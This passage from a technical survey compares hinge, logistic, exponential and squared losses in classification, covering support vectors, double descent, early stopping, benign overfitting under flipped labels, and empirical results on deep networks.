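Suppose all the training inputs are at right angles to each other. Moving the weights along one input then changes only that example's margin. Raising any margin above 1 would lengthen the weight vector, so the shortest vector with all margins at least 1 has every margin exactly 1. Every example is therefore a support vector, and the max-margin classifier is also the minimum-norm fit to the labels.

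Random inputs with many features are nearly at right angles to each other, but their small overlaps add up over many examples. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) shows that every example is a support vector exactly when each one has a margin below 1 under the minimum-norm fit to all the others.

With n examples and d independent features of equal variance, the margin of a left-out example has a typical size of about √(n/d) when d is much larger than n. The largest of n such margins is about √(2 log n) times bigger, so keeping them all below 1 takes about 2n log n features. Ardeshir and coauthors later located the transition at this point. For 1,000 examples, it is about 14,000 features, while the original proof by Muthukumar and colleagues required about 70,000.

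If some features vary much more than others, the inputs lie mostly along those features, and the number of features overstates the dimension of the data. Hsu and colleagues therefore use effective dimensions, one of which is the total variance of the features divided by the largest variance. Their guarantee that every training point is a support vector requires this dimension to be well above n log n, where n is the number of training points, though a smaller value can be enough in practice. In an example with 32 training points and wave-shaped features, all 32 were support vectors when this dimension was 21.6, but only 18 were when it was 2.2.

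The test losses can differ even though the classifier is the same, because only the logistic loss keeps enlarging the outputs after every training margin has reached 1.

### The right sign with the wrong value

Muthukumar and colleagues also asked how well the minimum-norm fit predicts. In their model, a single feature determines the true output, and the sign of that output determines the class. The feature belongs to a small favoured group of features with larger variance than the rest. Their main experiment used 529 examples and 12,167 features, 23 of them favoured. The favoured group's share of the total variance is n^(−q), where n is the number of examples, so a larger q means the group is favoured less.

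As n grows, with n^(3/2) features and √n of them favoured, there are three regimes:

| q | Favoured share of variance at n = 529 | Error in predicting real values | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 4.3% | tends to zero | tends to zero |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.9% to 4.3% | as bad as always predicting zero | tends to zero |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.2% to 0.9% | as bad as always predicting zero | tends to 50% |

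In the middle regime the fitted outputs are far too small but usually have the right sign. This happens when survival, S, is small but still much larger than contamination, C. Survival is the fraction of the true feature's weight that the fit recovers, and contamination is the typical size of the random contribution from all the other features on a new input. If the true outputs have variance 1, the mean squared error is (1 − S)² + C², and the classification error is ½ − arctan(S/C)/π.

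| Survival | Contamination | Mean squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 47% |

Predicting real values requires S near 1 and C near 0, but classification requires only that C be small compared with S.

A simpler model with waves as features shows where the missing weight goes. If the training points are evenly spaced, many high-frequency waves take exactly the same values at those points as a slow one, and the minimum-norm fit divides the weight among all of them. Suppose the slow wave is the true one and the fit gives it 300 times as much weight as each of 1,000 high-frequency waves. The true wave then gets 23% of the weight and the others share 77%. Between the training points, the high-frequency waves differ from each other and largely cancel, leaving a typical error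 of 0.024 against a signal of 0.23.

Flipping a random fraction ν of the training labels multiplies the survival by 1 − 2ν. This weakens the signal but does not change the regimes if we count errors against the true classes.

The same models are a hard test for margin theory. When every training margin is 1, the main term of the standard margin bound for linear classifiers is 4‖w‖‖X‖/n, where ‖X‖ is defined as in the spectral bound for networks. With d features of equal variance, ‖w‖ is about √(n/d) and ‖X‖ is about √(nd). The term is therefore about 4 for any number of features, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bounds that use the whole distribution of margins do no better, because all the margins are equal.

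Margins also did not predict whether adding features would reduce test error. In experiments with 32 examples, the normalised margin grew with the number of features on two kinds of data. Adding features raised test error when the features were independent with equal variance, but lowered it when each feature was a noisy copy of one informative number.

### Where the error peaks under logistic and squared loss

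With fewer features, the losses produce different classifiers, and their test errors peak at different ratios of features to examples. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calculates the test error of gradient descent on the logistic loss, run to its limit, when the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. *Analytic Study of Double Descent in Binary Classification* (Kini and Thrampoulidis, 2020) does the same for the squared loss.

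In logistic regression, the training data become separable once there are enough features. Below that threshold the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and above it the weights grow without bound while their direction approaches the max-margin direction. Separating the data only requires predictions with the right signs, so it needs at most half as many features as examples, and fewer if the classes are easy to tell apart. For two round Gaussian clouds whose centres lie s standard deviations either side of the midpoint, the formula of Deng and colleagues gives a threshold of 0.5 features per example when s = 0 and the labels are pure noise, 0.27 when s = 1, and 0.05 when s = 2.

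For the squared loss, the threshold is always one feature per example, because the fit has to reproduce every label exactly. Only one weight vector does so at the threshold, and it is typically very large and dominated by noise. Kini and Thrampoulidis proved that the test error there tends to 50%, however strong the signal.

The two sets of formulas give the following test errors for s = 2, where the best possible error is 2.3%. The signal is the same in every row, so the extra features contain only noise.

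| Features per example | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 15.5% |

The squared loss is better at 0.1, where a linear model can separate the data but is far from fitting them exactly, and much worse at 1. By 10 the losses give the same results to the precision shown, as expected when nearly every example is a support vector.

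Under the logistic loss, the error in this table rises slowly and never falls. A second descent appears if the extra features also carry signal, as they do in the main examples of both papers. Deng and colleagues found the lowest error above the threshold when each new feature is equally informative, but it can lie below the threshold when the features quickly become less informative. Their calculation is also a problem for margin bounds, because above the threshold the standard bound's main term falls steadily as features are added, even when the true error falls and then rises.

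Kini and Thrampoulidis compared the logistic and squared losses, each with its own best number of features. The logistic loss had the lower error in one of their settings, and the squared loss did in another. However, the logistic loss was much less sensitive to a bad choice of model size.

More training data can increase the error under both losses, because it moves the threshold to a larger number of features. In one example with the squared loss, a classifier used about half the available features. Its error was lowest with the smallest of three training sets and highest with the largest, which put the model close to its threshold.

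### Noisy labels and early stopping

These curves describe what training converges to. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies earlier stages of training. It assumes that the true probability of each label follows a logistic model, so logistic regression is the right method and the labels are unavoidably noisy.

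One simulation used 1,000 examples with 2,000 features. The variance of the i-th feature was 1/i², and only the first 100 features affected the label. The labels were noisy enough that even the true weights would misclassify about 29% of new examples. During training, the expected logistic loss and the error on new data both came close to their best possible values, then rose as the classifier began to fit every training label.

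Wu and colleagues proved that whenever the weights grow without bound and settle in some direction, the expected logistic loss becomes infinite, because some new examples always fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1, although the true ones lie in between. In the simulated problem, the mean squared gap between predicted and true probabilities would end up at 0.10 or more whatever the final direction, which corresponds to a typical gap of at least 32 percentage points.

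Early stopping prevents this because gradient descent does not stray far before it overfits. For small enough steps of size η on any smooth convex training loss L, and any fixed weights u,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

Let u be the true weights. While the training loss is above that of u, the inequality gives ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so the learned weights are at most twice as long as the true ones. If training stops when the two losses first match, the learned weights fit the data about as well as the true weights and are not much longer. Classifiers with short weights have similar losses on training and new data. Wu and colleagues proved that, with a stopping time chosen in a similar way, the expected logistic loss tends to its minimum as n grows for every problem of this kind. The predicted probabilities therefore approach the true ones and, by the general bound on excess error,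 the error also tends to its minimum.

Rescaling the outputs could repair much of the infinite loss, but it cannot repair the direction of the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared errors, which do not depend on scale. They considered problems with on the order of n log n features, few of them relevant. There, the excess error of any linear classifier that fits all the training labels is at least of order 1/√(log n), so reaching a low excess error takes exponentially many examples. Early stopping needs only polynomially many. (The simulation has too few features for this theorem, though its error curve shows the same kind of harm.)

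Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, studied early stopping on data from two Gaussian clouds with a fixed share of labels flipped. Training stops when the weight vector is four times as long as the best one. If the variance of the i-th feature falls as 1/i², the worst-case excess error with n examples shrinks as n^(−2/3), the best rate any classifier can achieve. Going from 1,000 examples to a million cuts this error a hundredfold. With about n log n features, their lower limit on the excess error of linear classifiers that fit every label shrinks as 1/log n, so the same increase in data halves that limit.

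Both stopping rules depend on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorems are best read as guarantees for a well-tuned stopping time, which one would have to search for using validation data. Weight decay is a natural alternative to early stopping. Wu and colleagues proved that the weights after t steps are within 45° of the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty of ‖w‖²/(2ηt), and between 0.59 and 3.42 times as long. Their guarantees for early stopping carry over to weight decay with little change.

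### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

Other theorems appear to contradict these results by showing benign overfitting, in which a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly while its test error stays close to the best possible. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, prove that max-margin classifiers do this for a wide range of data if there are enough features for the noise vectors of different examples to be nearly at right angles.

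The linear example that caused trouble for uniform convergence shows how. It had 1,000 training inputs, each with one weakly informative coordinate and a million noise coordinates. Now flip 10% of the training labels. If we treat the noise vectors as exactly at right angles, the max-margin classifier gives these margins:

| Example | From the informative coordinate | From the example's own noise | Margin |
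|---|---|---|---|
| Training, right label | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Training, wrong label | −0.27 | 1.27 | 1 |
| New, right label | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

The classifier fits each wrong label by memorising that example's noise. New inputs don't share this noise, so memorising it changes their margins by only about 0.03. The classifier almost always predicts the true class of a new input.

The overfitting is benign for the error but not for the loss. If 10% of the test labels are also wrong, the error is 10%, the best possible, but the mean hinge loss on the test set is 0.79, compared with 0.2 for a classifier with outputs of ±1. Under logistic training, the outputs keep growing and the expected test loss becomes infinite, as in the theorem of Wu and colleagues.

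Whether the error stays low depends partly on how many weak directions there are to absorb the noise. In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the total variance is only 1.6 times that of the first feature, so the effective dimension defined above is less than two despite the 2,000 features. The noise in different examples therefore overlaps heavily, and a classifier can fit the wrong labels only by changing its predictions on other inputs.

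The number of features also has to grow fast enough. In the classification-only regime of Muthukumar and colleagues, contamination is of order √(n/d) for n examples and d features. With a million examples, √(n/d) is 0.27 if there are n log n features, and it shrinks extremely slowly as n grows. With n^(3/2) features it is 0.03. So the exponential sample sizes probably come from having only slightly more features than examples, and need not apply to every classifier that fits its data.

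Adding features helps only if the fitted model retains enough of the signal. Suppose there are n examples and d features of equal variance, only one of which matters. The share of the signal that the model retains (survival) then falls as n/d. Interference from the other features (contamination) falls more slowly, so the error tends to 50% as features are added. Favouring the features that matter prevents this, as does a signal that grows with the number of features.

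Whether a tilt in the weights causes errors also depends on how close new examples lie to the boundary. In the example with a million noise coordinates, they all lie well away from it, so a small tilt causes no errors. In the models of early stopping, many examples lie near the boundary, and any tilt misclassifies some of them.

Theorists have not fully worked out these conditions, even for linear models. Hashimoto and colleagues note that earlier theorems on noisy labels covered only weak signals, and they extend the theory to strong ones. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds a constant offset, which gives all inputs a shared coordinate and so makes them less nearly orthogonal. The offset brings extra conditions, which are most demanding when labels are noisy but do not change the threshold if the noise in the inputs is equal in every direction.

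### From linear models to networks

Networks behave like these linear models in some ways. The hinge-loss networks needed fewer weights to fit real digits than random labels, just as a stronger signal lowers the logistic threshold here. For random labels, they needed about 0.35 weights per example, not far from the linear classifier's 0.5. Early stopping removed their peak in test error. The logistic loss on misclassified examples also keeps growing in networks.

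The equivalence of the losses carries over much less well to neural networks. It assumes fixed features, but a network learns its features and can learn different ones under different losses. The last layer of a trained network is a linear classifier, but it often has only hundreds or thousands of features, far fewer than 2n log n, which is more than a million for 50,000 training images. Counting all the network's weights instead does not help, because they are not weights on independent features.

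Very wide networks whose features barely change during training behave like linear models with a huge number of fixed features, so they are closer to the linear theory than other networks are. But these features depend on each other in complicated ways, and Muthukumar and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to such models.

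## ReLU networks trained on flipped labels

At a margin of −5, the slope has magnitude 1 for the hinge loss, 0.99 for the logistic loss and 148 for the exponential loss. A training example with a flipped label can easily reach such a margin, because a network that has learned the true rule confidently predicts the class opposite to the label.

Suppose a network has a margin of 5 on each of 90 correctly labelled examples and −5 on each of 10 flipped ones. The table adds up the magnitudes of the loss's slopes at these margins. Each magnitude is the weight of one example in the next gradient step.

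| Loss | 90 examples with true labels | Ten examples with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.61 | 1,484 |
| Logistic | 0.60 | 9.9 |
| Hinge | 0 | 10 |

The ten flipped examples dominate the gradient under all three losses. The hinge and logistic losses limit each flipped example's weight to about one. The exponential loss has no such limit, so a step size that suits ordinary examples is far too large for the flipped ones.

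At the start of training, all margins are near zero, so every example has about the same weight in the gradient under all three losses. The correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first because they are the majority. The flipped examples dominate it only after the network has fitted most of the others.

Once the network has fitted every example, the slope at a margin of −5 no longer matters, and the exponential and logistic losses behave almost alike. Flipped examples probably still have some of the smallest margins, so they keep some extra weight under both losses. A deep network may also keep features it learned in response to large early gradients, whereas a linear model ends up in the same direction under both losses.

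### Three outcomes under the hinge loss

George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, worked out when a network fits flipped labels and when this harms its predictions. Every input in their model has length 1 and the form

x = ±(√s · v + √(1 − s) · noise).

Each input x combines a signal along a fixed direction v, with its sign given by the true class, and noise along a random unit vector at right angles to v. The signal share s is the fraction of the input's squared length that comes from the signal. The rule "predict the sign of v·x" separates the true classes with margin √s and is right on every new example, however small s is. Of the n training examples in d dimensions, k have flipped labels.

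The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Half of the units push the output towards one class and half towards the other. Training changes only their input weights, using gradient descent with small steps from very small random initial values. George and colleagues proved three results, which the table gives without constants. The second column shows the ranges for 1,000 examples, ten with flipped labels, in 100 million dimensions, if every constant were 1.

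| Signal share s | Example | Training hinge loss | Error on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/√(nd) | below 0.000003 | zero on every example | at least 1/8 |
| √(log n/d) to 1/n | 0.00026 to 0.001 | zero on every example | close to zero |
| 1/n to 1/k | 0.001 to 0.1 | zero on true labels, 1 on each flipped label | close to zero |

The rows describe harmful overfitting, benign overfitting and no overfitting. "Close to zero" means at most e^(−cds²) for some constant c.

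Two rough comparisons explain the limits. The correctly labelled examples all share the signal, so together they shift the output at a flipped example towards its true class by about ns. The flipped example's own noise can shift the output towards the flipped label by about 1, so the network fits that label if s is well below 1/n. On a new example, interference from the training examples' noise adds up to about √(n/d), as in the linear models. The signal outweighs this interference if ns is larger than √(n/d), or equivalently if s is above 1/√(nd).

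The harmful overfitting result holds for any number of flipped labels, including none. In this setting, the network predicts badly because the signal is too weak for gradient descent to find.

The result for strong signals is proved only when at most about 1% of the labels are wrong, a limit that comes from the constants in the proof.

### Two phases of training

In the first phase, no example has reached a margin of 1, so the hinge loss has a slope of −1 on every example. The correctly labelled examples, which are the majority, move the weights in the signal direction until their losses are small.

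In the second phase, these examples have margins close to 1. An example stops contributing to the gradient when its loss reaches zero, and starts again when updates from other examples pull its margin below 1. Meanwhile, the loss on the flipped examples keeps its full slope.

What happens to a flipped example then depends on the hidden units that respond to it. When the signal is weak enough for benign overfitting, at least one unit that pushes the output towards the wrong label keeps responding to the example. George and colleagues prove that updates from the correctly labelled examples are spread over too many units to switch all such units off. Training then strengthens the remaining unit's response until the example's margin reaches 1.

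When the signal is stronger, only units that push the output towards the true class are active on the flipped example. The example's gradient shrinks their activations until they are all zero. The network then outputs exactly zero on this example, and its hinge loss stays at 1. The example has no further effect on training because an inactive ReLU has zero slope.

George and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions and 5% of the labels flipped. The test hinge loss changed sharply near s = 0.6/n, but this does not confirm their theorems' account of the transition. They interpret the change as one from harmful to benign overfitting, whereas in their theorems the change at 1/n is between benign overfitting and no overfitting. The theorem on benign overfitting also requires the dimension d to be at least of order n² log n, which allows fewer than 20 examples if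 d is 1,000 and the constant is 1.

### The same question under the logistic loss

In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) had already proved benign overfitting for the logistic loss in a network with smoothed leaky ReLUs, which let negative values through at a reduced slope. The inputs come from two clusters, and an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, up to a small constant fraction.

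Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied ordinary ReLUs under the logistic loss. Each of their inputs has two patches, one with the signal and one with noise, and the network applies the same filters to both. Converted to signal shares, and without constants, the three sets of results are close:

| Work | Loss | Hidden units | Signal shares with proved benign overfitting |
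|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Logistic | Smoothed leaky ReLU | 1/√(nd) to 1/n |
| Kou and colleagues | Logistic | ReLU on separate patches | 1/√(nd) to 1/n, apart from logarithms |
| George and colleagues | Hinge | ReLU on whole inputs | √(log n/d) to 1/n |

Kou and colleagues proved that the lower limit is sharp in their model. Below it, the test error exceeds the noise rate by at least 10 percentage points. The lower limit for the hinge loss is higher by a factor of √(n log n), or about 83 with 1,000 examples. This difference may come only from the proof, since no theorem shows that the hinge loss overfits harmfully between the two limits. George and colleagues themselves suggest that benign overfitting extends down to roughly 1/√(nd).

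The stated error rates differ because Frei and Kou count errors against noisy test labels, while George counts them against true labels. The best possible error is therefore the noise rate in Frei and Kou's theorems and zero in George's.

The third outcome, in which the network never fits the flipped labels, is also weak evidence for a special property of the hinge loss. An example that activates no ReLU has zero gradient under the logistic loss too. With leaky ReLUs, every unit passes on some gradient, so an example cannot lose its gradient this way. The logistic theorems also assume a signal share below about 1/n, which excludes the range where George and colleagues found this outcome.

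The loss changes how the proofs work. Frei and colleagues show that the loss's slopes at any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training, so the flipped examples never dominate. This holds because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles and all the margins grow at similar rates. Under the hinge loss, the ratio of slopes becomes infinite when one example has reached zero loss and another has not, so George and colleagues count updates instead.

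The choice of training loss also affects the test loss. When hinge training stops, the network's output on a new example comes only from the signal, with a margin of order ns. If ns is small, the mean test hinge loss is close to 1, the loss of a network that always outputs zero, even though the trained network classifies nearly every new example correctly. Under the logistic loss, new examples with flipped labels keep raising the test loss, as in linear models.

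Later work requires fewer input dimensions. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) proves that overfitting with the hinge loss can be benign or harmful when the input dimension d is only of order n, the number of training examples. It attributes both outcomes to approximate margin maximisation. The signal-to-noise ratio determines which one occurs, so a tendency towards large margins is not enough to make overfitting benign.

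*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all the neural-network results need far more dimensions than examples. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) is an exception. Some hidden units in its network start out active only on tiny regions of the input space, so they can fit noisy labels with narrow spikes while the rest of the network learns a smooth function. This removes the need for high dimension but requires an initialization designed for the purpose.

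### Networks that memorise real images

Real networks can fit wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing any settings. Once the networks started to fit the random labels, they quickly fitted them perfectly. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the test error approached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was awkward for the classical theory. If networks predicted well because they could express only simple functions, they should have failed to fit random labels.

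Fitting flipped labels often greatly reduces test accuracy on real images. In *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on pairs of similar classes and tested them on true labels. With the logistic loss, a convolutional network that distinguished cats from dogs was 87.3% accurate when trained without flipped labels, 78.9% with 20% flipped and 58.5% with 40% flipped.

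The model's capacity matters at least as much as the loss. On a pair of MNIST digits with 40% of the labels flipped, logistic regression was still 92.1% accurate, but a small convolutional network was only 62.9% accurate. Both used the logistic loss, and without flipped labels the network was slightly more accurate of the two.

Flipped labels reduce test accuracy late in training. In *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021), networks trained to tell cats from dogs with 20% of the labels flipped first learned a rough version of the true rule. They then memorised wrong labels, and their test accuracy fell. Cutting the step size after 75 epochs let them memorise many more. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) found the same order in a linear model with 50 examples in 100 dimensions, so depth is not the cause.

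Networks may memorise human labelling errors more readily than uniformly flipped labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared the two at the same noise level and found this pattern in networks trained with cross-entropy. People tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading, so their errors follow patterns that a network can learn.

### Losses designed for wrong labels

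Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a simple condition for a loss to tolerate label noise. For two classes, the condition is that φ(m) + φ(−m) equals a constant C at every margin m, where φ is the loss. Suppose each label flips with probability ν below ½. The expected loss on noisy labels is then

(1 − ν) × (true-label loss) + ν × (C − true-label loss) = νC + (1 − 2ν) × (true-label loss).

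The noise only shifts and shrinks the expected loss, so the same classifier minimises it with or without noise.

None of the three losses meets the condition that ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is the same for every margin m. At m = 0, the sum is 2 for the hinge loss, 1.4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the exponential loss. At m = 5, it is 6, 5 and 148. The hinge loss meets the condition between −1 and 1, where it is a straight line, but training does not confine outputs to that range.

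*Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives a small example of the hinge loss failing. Two negative points lie on a line at 5 and 10, and a positive point lies at 11. If each label flips with probability 0.3, the linear rule with the lowest expected hinge loss puts the boundary at 8 and misclassifies the point at 10.

Losses that do meet the condition include the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), and the ramp loss, a hinge loss that levels off at 2 for large negative margins, according to *RoLNiP* (2023). Ghosh and colleagues used the mean absolute error (MAE), which equals 2 − 2p when the network gives the labelled class probability p. They compared it with cross-entropy and the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. The table shows accuracy on true test labels, averaged over six runs.

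| Data | Loss | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | Squared | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Squared | 80.7% | 70.3% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |
| Reuters newswire | Cross-entropy | 78.4% | 69.1% | 46.7% |
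| Reuters newswire | Squared | 79.2% | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| Reuters newswire | MAE | 80.8% | 75.5% | 63.6% |

Mean absolute error (MAE) was more robust to flipped labels than cross-entropy on all six data sets that Ghosh and colleagues tried. They rank the squared loss between the two and attribute this to its being bounded, but it did worse than cross-entropy on the newswire articles.

These results are probably due more to the slope of MAE than to the symmetry condition. For two classes, the slope at a margin of −5 is only 0.013, so an example that strongly contradicts what the network has learned has almost no influence. The symmetry condition concerns expected loss, while a network large enough to fit every training label can drive MAE towards zero on the wrong labels as well. The finite-sample guarantee in the same work assumes a model whose capacity is small relative to its data.

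The small slope also slows training on difficult examples whose labels are correct. On one large collection of news stories without added noise, MAE reached 87.3% accuracy and cross-entropy reached 91.3%. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) proposed a compromise between the two losses.

Even this type of loss may only delay memorisation. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy with generalised cross-entropy and another leading robust loss improves quickly at first, but later levels off or falls in several noisy settings.

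*Planning to Learn* (2026) measured memorisation directly, by tracking the average probability that the network gave to the flipped labels. Under cross-entropy, this probability dipped early, then rose for the rest of training. Under an alternative "horizon loss", it followed the same course for half of training, then fell to about a third of its final value under cross-entropy. On a ResNet-50, the horizon loss improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points with 10% label noise and by 7.3 points with 50%.

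### Which of the three losses degrades most

The exponential loss probably degrades most under flipped labels, but the evidence comes from its slope and AdaBoost's poor results on noisy labels, not from deep networks. Sypherd and colleagues came closest to testing it in networks. Their family of losses includes the exponential loss at α = ½, the logistic loss at α = 1 and the sigmoid loss in the limit of large α. They searched only α values from 0.8 upwards, because gradients explode when α is very small. At a margin of −5, the slope is 3.5 for α = 0.8 and 148 for the exponential loss.

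With 20% or more of the labels flipped, the best α was nearly always above 1, which moves the loss from the logistic towards the sigmoid. For the cat and dog network with 40% flipped, α = 7 raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.2%. Sypherd and colleagues chose the best α by its test accuracy, which exaggerates the gains somewhat, but selection alone can't explain a gain of 6.7 points.

The evidence favours the hinge loss over the logistic (cross-entropy) loss. In *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, Janocha and Czarnecki (2017) trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST with increasing shares of wrong training labels. Networks with hidden layers withstood the noise better under the hinge loss and its squared and cubed versions than under cross-entropy. In linear models the order was reversed. The networks were trained with dropout, which switched off a random half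 of the units at a time. This makes wrong labels harder to memorise, so the ranking may not hold for networks trained until they fit every label.

*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the hinge loss to outperform the logistic loss. For the class of problems it studies, ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss approach the lowest possible error at the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, as the amount of data grows. Networks trained with the logistic loss converge more slowly because that loss also makes them estimate the probability of each label, which classification does not require.

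## Direct comparisons of the losses on deep networks

On benchmarks with mostly correct labels, hinge losses have often done slightly better than cross-entropy, but the differences depend heavily on tuning. These comparisons mostly report accuracy, so they give little direct evidence about test loss.

### Hinge losses against cross-entropy

Tang (2013), in *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines*, replaced the usual softmax and cross-entropy with the squared hinge loss, applied to each class separately (one-against-the-rest). This loss is zero if the correct class's output is at least 1 and every other output is at most −1.

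| Data | Network | Test error: cross-entropy | Test error: squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions, 7 classes | Convolutional | 29.9% | 28.8% |
| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 512 units | 0.99% | 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 14.0% | 11.9% |

The gap on MNIST is 12 digits out of 10,000, which could easily be chance. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 210 images, and there Tang chose the learning rate (step size) and weight penalty separately for each loss.

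Tang attributed the improvement to the loss rather than to easier optimisation. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with cross-entropy had a lower training cross-entropy than the hinge network (0.072 against 0.353, with weight penalties included) but made more errors. When Tang continued training the finished hinge network with cross-entropy, its error gradually rose from 11.9% towards 14%. The cross-entropy training had its own weight penalty and learning rate, however, so the loss may not be the only cause of the higher error.

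The network trained with cross-entropy had a squared hinge loss of 213, compared with 0.313 for the other network. This difference is weak evidence about its margins, because the softmax depends only on differences between outputs. For example, a network that outputs 20 for the correct class and 10 for each of nine others has a cross-entropy of 0.0004 but a squared hinge loss of 9 × 11² = 1,089. Subtracting 15 from every output leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and reduces the squared hinge loss to zero.

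Janocha and Czarnecki compared twelve losses in 2017, including the plain, squared and cubed hinge. Their MNIST networks had up to five hidden layers of 512 units, and their CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers. On MNIST, hinge-type losses gave the best test accuracy in networks with hidden layers, and the squared and cubed versions learned fastest. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

All the MNIST networks trained for 100,000 steps at the same low learning rate. This favours losses that learn quickly, so part of the accuracy advantage may come from speed. Janocha and Czarnecki suggest that training is faster when the slope of the loss is piecewise linear rather than piecewise constant. Of the twelve losses, only the squared loss and the squared hinge qualify. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) singles out the squared hinge among five common losses for similar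 properties of its slope. But the cubed hinge, whose slope is curved, was also among the fastest, so piecewise linearity can't be the whole explanation.

Later results are less favourable to the hinge loss. *EXACT* (2022), which proposes a loss that directly maximises accuracy, found the hinge loss best on MNIST, but results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 were mixed. On CIFAR-100, the new loss beat both the hinge loss and cross-entropy. A modified hinge loss had made quantised networks, which store numbers with few bits, more tolerant of hardware errors when their weights had only one bit. *MCEL* (2026) reports that at somewhat higher precision, networks trained with this loss were much less accurate than those trained with cross-entropy, and training often failed to converge.

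### More than one multiclass hinge

With two classes there is one standard hinge loss, but with more there are several. Let z_y be the correct class's output and z_j the output for a wrong class j. Besides the one-against-the-rest form, the two main versions are:

- Weston–Watkins: the sum, over all wrong classes, of max(0, 1 − z_y + z_j)
- Crammer–Singer: max(0, 1 − z_y + the largest wrong output)

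Papers use the name "multi-class hinge loss" for both formulas. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) uses it for the first, and *Resource-Efficient Gesture Recognition through Convexified Attention* (2026) uses it for the second.

The two versions can lead to different predictions when labels are ambiguous. The table shows the outputs that minimise the expected loss at a single input with three possible classes.

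| Class probabilities | Crammer–Singer | Weston–Watkins | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | All three equal | First class ahead by 1 | First class ahead by 0.29 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | All three equal | First two equal, both 1 ahead of the third | First ahead of the second by 0.12 and of the third by 1.10 |

The Crammer–Singer loss favours no class unless one has a probability above one half. If the first output in the top row rises by a small amount a, the loss falls by a when the first class is correct, which happens 40% of the time, and rises by a the other 60%, so it rises on average. The Weston–Watkins loss finds the most likely class in the top row but not in the second row. Cross-entropy ranks the classes correctly in both.

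This weakness should matter little on benchmarks where nearly every image has one clear label. The size of the gradients is a more practical problem. At the start of training on 1,000 classes, all the outputs are roughly equal, so the Weston–Watkins loss is about 999 and the Crammer–Singer loss about 1. The Weston–Watkins gradient on the correct output is 999 times as large, and it lowers all the wrong outputs instead of only the largest. A learning rate that suits one version can work very badly for the other. A poor result for "the hinge loss" on a task with many classes may therefore be due to the version used or its tuning.

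### The squared loss: outputs with a finite target

Training with the squared loss gives every output a finite target, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, with five random initialisations for each. The squared loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on 22 of the tasks. The table shows some of the larger differences, along with two image tasks where the losses performed similarly. The last column gives results for networks trained with the squared loss for only as many epochs as cross-entropy had needed.

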